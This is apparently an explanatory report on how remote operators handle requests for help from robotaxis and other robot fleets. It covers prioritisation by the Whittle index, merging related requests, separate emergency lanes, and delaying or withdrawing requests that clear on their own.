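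In simulations on a map of Waterloo, Ontario, with two to five robots, the quick method achieved more than 80% of the best possible saving and ran about 100 times faster. No people took part, so these figures don't measure operators' performance. The method ranks robots by travel time saved, so it would put a car that could save ten minutes ahead of one that could save two, even if the second was blocking an ambulance. A company could rank robots by harm prevented instead, but would then have to retest how close the method came to the best order.

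For robots already on the road, Dahiya used a different calculation, the Whittle index. It uses the probabilities that a working robot will get stuck and that a stuck one will recover, with and without an operator's help. A robot's index is the penalty for using an operator at which helping the robot and leaving it alone would be equally good. Available operators help the robots with the highest indices, which can include one that is still moving but likely to get stuck soon.

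The software can calculate each robot's index separately, so it has far fewer states to consider. A robot with ten tasks has 21 possible states: normal or stuck on each task, or finished. Five such robots have about 4.1 million combined states, but only 105 when each robot is treated separately. In simulations, the index performed nearly as well as the best possible policy and better than simpler rules, such as looking only one or two steps ahead.

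Separate calculation relies on the model's assumption that what happens to one robot doesn't affect the others. That assumption didn't hold in San Francisco, where robotaxis were blocking each other.

### Requests that belong together

When four robotaxis are lined up at a dark junction, the three behind cannot move until an agent answers the first car's request. Merging the four requests into one, headed by the first car's, would leave the agent one decision instead of four. If all 200 requests a minute in the blackout example had come from lines of four cars, merging would have left 50, well within the agents' capacity. Real requests would not group so neatly, but removing three in ten would have been enough.

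Some groups of robots need a single operator even when many are free. If two robotaxis meet nose to nose in a narrow street and each has its own operator, both operators may tell their cars to reverse, or both may wait for the other to move. One operator who can see both cars can pick one to back up. When several cars block each other in a ring, reversing a car that has not asked for help may clear the block.

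One fault can also set off many calls in a robot team. If a warehouse loses its wireless network, 20 robots may each report a lost connection, and an operator who restarts them one by one will fix nothing. Milford Haven was partly similar, because the closed valve upset one piece of equipment after another and each had its own alarms.

Software can merge requests by finding ones that are close in place and time, then checking whether a single cause would explain them. This is fairly easy for a line of cars, because the software has every car's position and heading. In a complicated failure, the cause may be unclear until an engineer has investigated. Robinson and colleagues' underground search team merged repeated sightings of the same object, but did not test whether this helped the operator find more objects. Recognising the same object twice is also easier than recognising a single cause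 behind requests that report different problems.

Merging requests fails when it hides one that looks like the others but involves a different problem. For example, the third car in a line of stopped cars may have an ambulance behind it or a passenger who has collapsed. A safer design would give the merged request the priority of its most urgent member, show how many robots it covers and split off any robot that reports something new. It would also keep the request open until every robot is moving again, because the first car may leave while the second remains stopped.

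### An emergency lane

In the blackout example, a separate queue for emergencies cut their calculated wait from more than four minutes to almost nothing. Waymo has not published response times that would show how much its Event Response Team achieves in practice.

A separate emergency lane depends on correct labels even more than a ranked list does. An operator working down a ranked list will eventually reach a mislabelled emergency, and may notice it sooner. With a separate lane, the emergency team never sees that request unless someone transfers it. Ordinary operators therefore need a quick way to transfer requests and no reason to hesitate. A company would discourage these transfers if it counted them as mistakes or judged operators on how many requests they closed.

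If real emergencies are rare, the emergency team will either sit idle or spend its time on false alarms. In the imaginary fleet, 96% of the urgent flags sent to this team would be false. The separate lane would keep the team from being flooded with requests, but it could make distrust worse, because the team would no longer see the ordinary requests that the software had sorted correctly. Cleveland Clinic's direct emergency calls were more reliable because technicians had checked the alarms first, and about one in four calls was followed by a cardiac arrest.

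### Holding requests back and taking them off the screen

Many requests clear without an operator's help, and a screen can deal with these before or after they appear. Holding each request back for a few seconds keeps the shortest problems off the screen. Suppose a fleet sends 100 requests an hour and 70 clear within 15 seconds. With a 15-second hold, operators would see only the other 30, each 15 seconds later than without the hold.

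Hospital studies found that delays of this length removed at least half of oxygen alarms, but they did not show how much faster nurses answered the rest. In Bahodi and colleagues' experiment with straying robots, delaying each warning by six seconds would have spared people warnings about robots that recovered on their own, but the other robots would have stopped before their warnings appeared.

The length of the hold should therefore depend on where the robot is, with no hold on a railway crossing or in a live traffic lane. The problem of labels arises again here, because a robot that has lost track of its position may not detect that it is on a crossing. When the position is uncertain, it is safer to send the request immediately.

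If a problem clears after the robot has asked for help, taking the expired request off the screen saves an operator from opening it. In a surge, this can shorten the queue considerably. But the robot has to correctly detect that its problem is over. If a delivery robot used the tunnel robot's 4-centimetre limit to withdraw requests, it could rock back and forth by 5 centimetres on a railway line and withdraw its own call for help. A better rule would require the robot to have reached its next waypoint, or at least to have left the place where it got stuck.

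A request should also stay on the screen while an operator is working on it, even if the robot resolves the problem first. The operator may have noticed something the robot missed, and operators whose requests keep disappearing half-answered will learn to wait before opening the next one. The screen could mark the request "resolved by the robot" and leave the operator to close it.

Both tools can hide a fault that keeps coming back. A robot that gets stuck and frees itself 40 times a day may never appear on an operator's screen, although its wheel or sensor needs repair. Hills found that such frequent alarms also distort a plant's performance figures, and recommended finding them early and repairing or removing the source. A fleet can do the same by logging every hidden request and referring robots with recurring faults to a mechanic instead of an operator.
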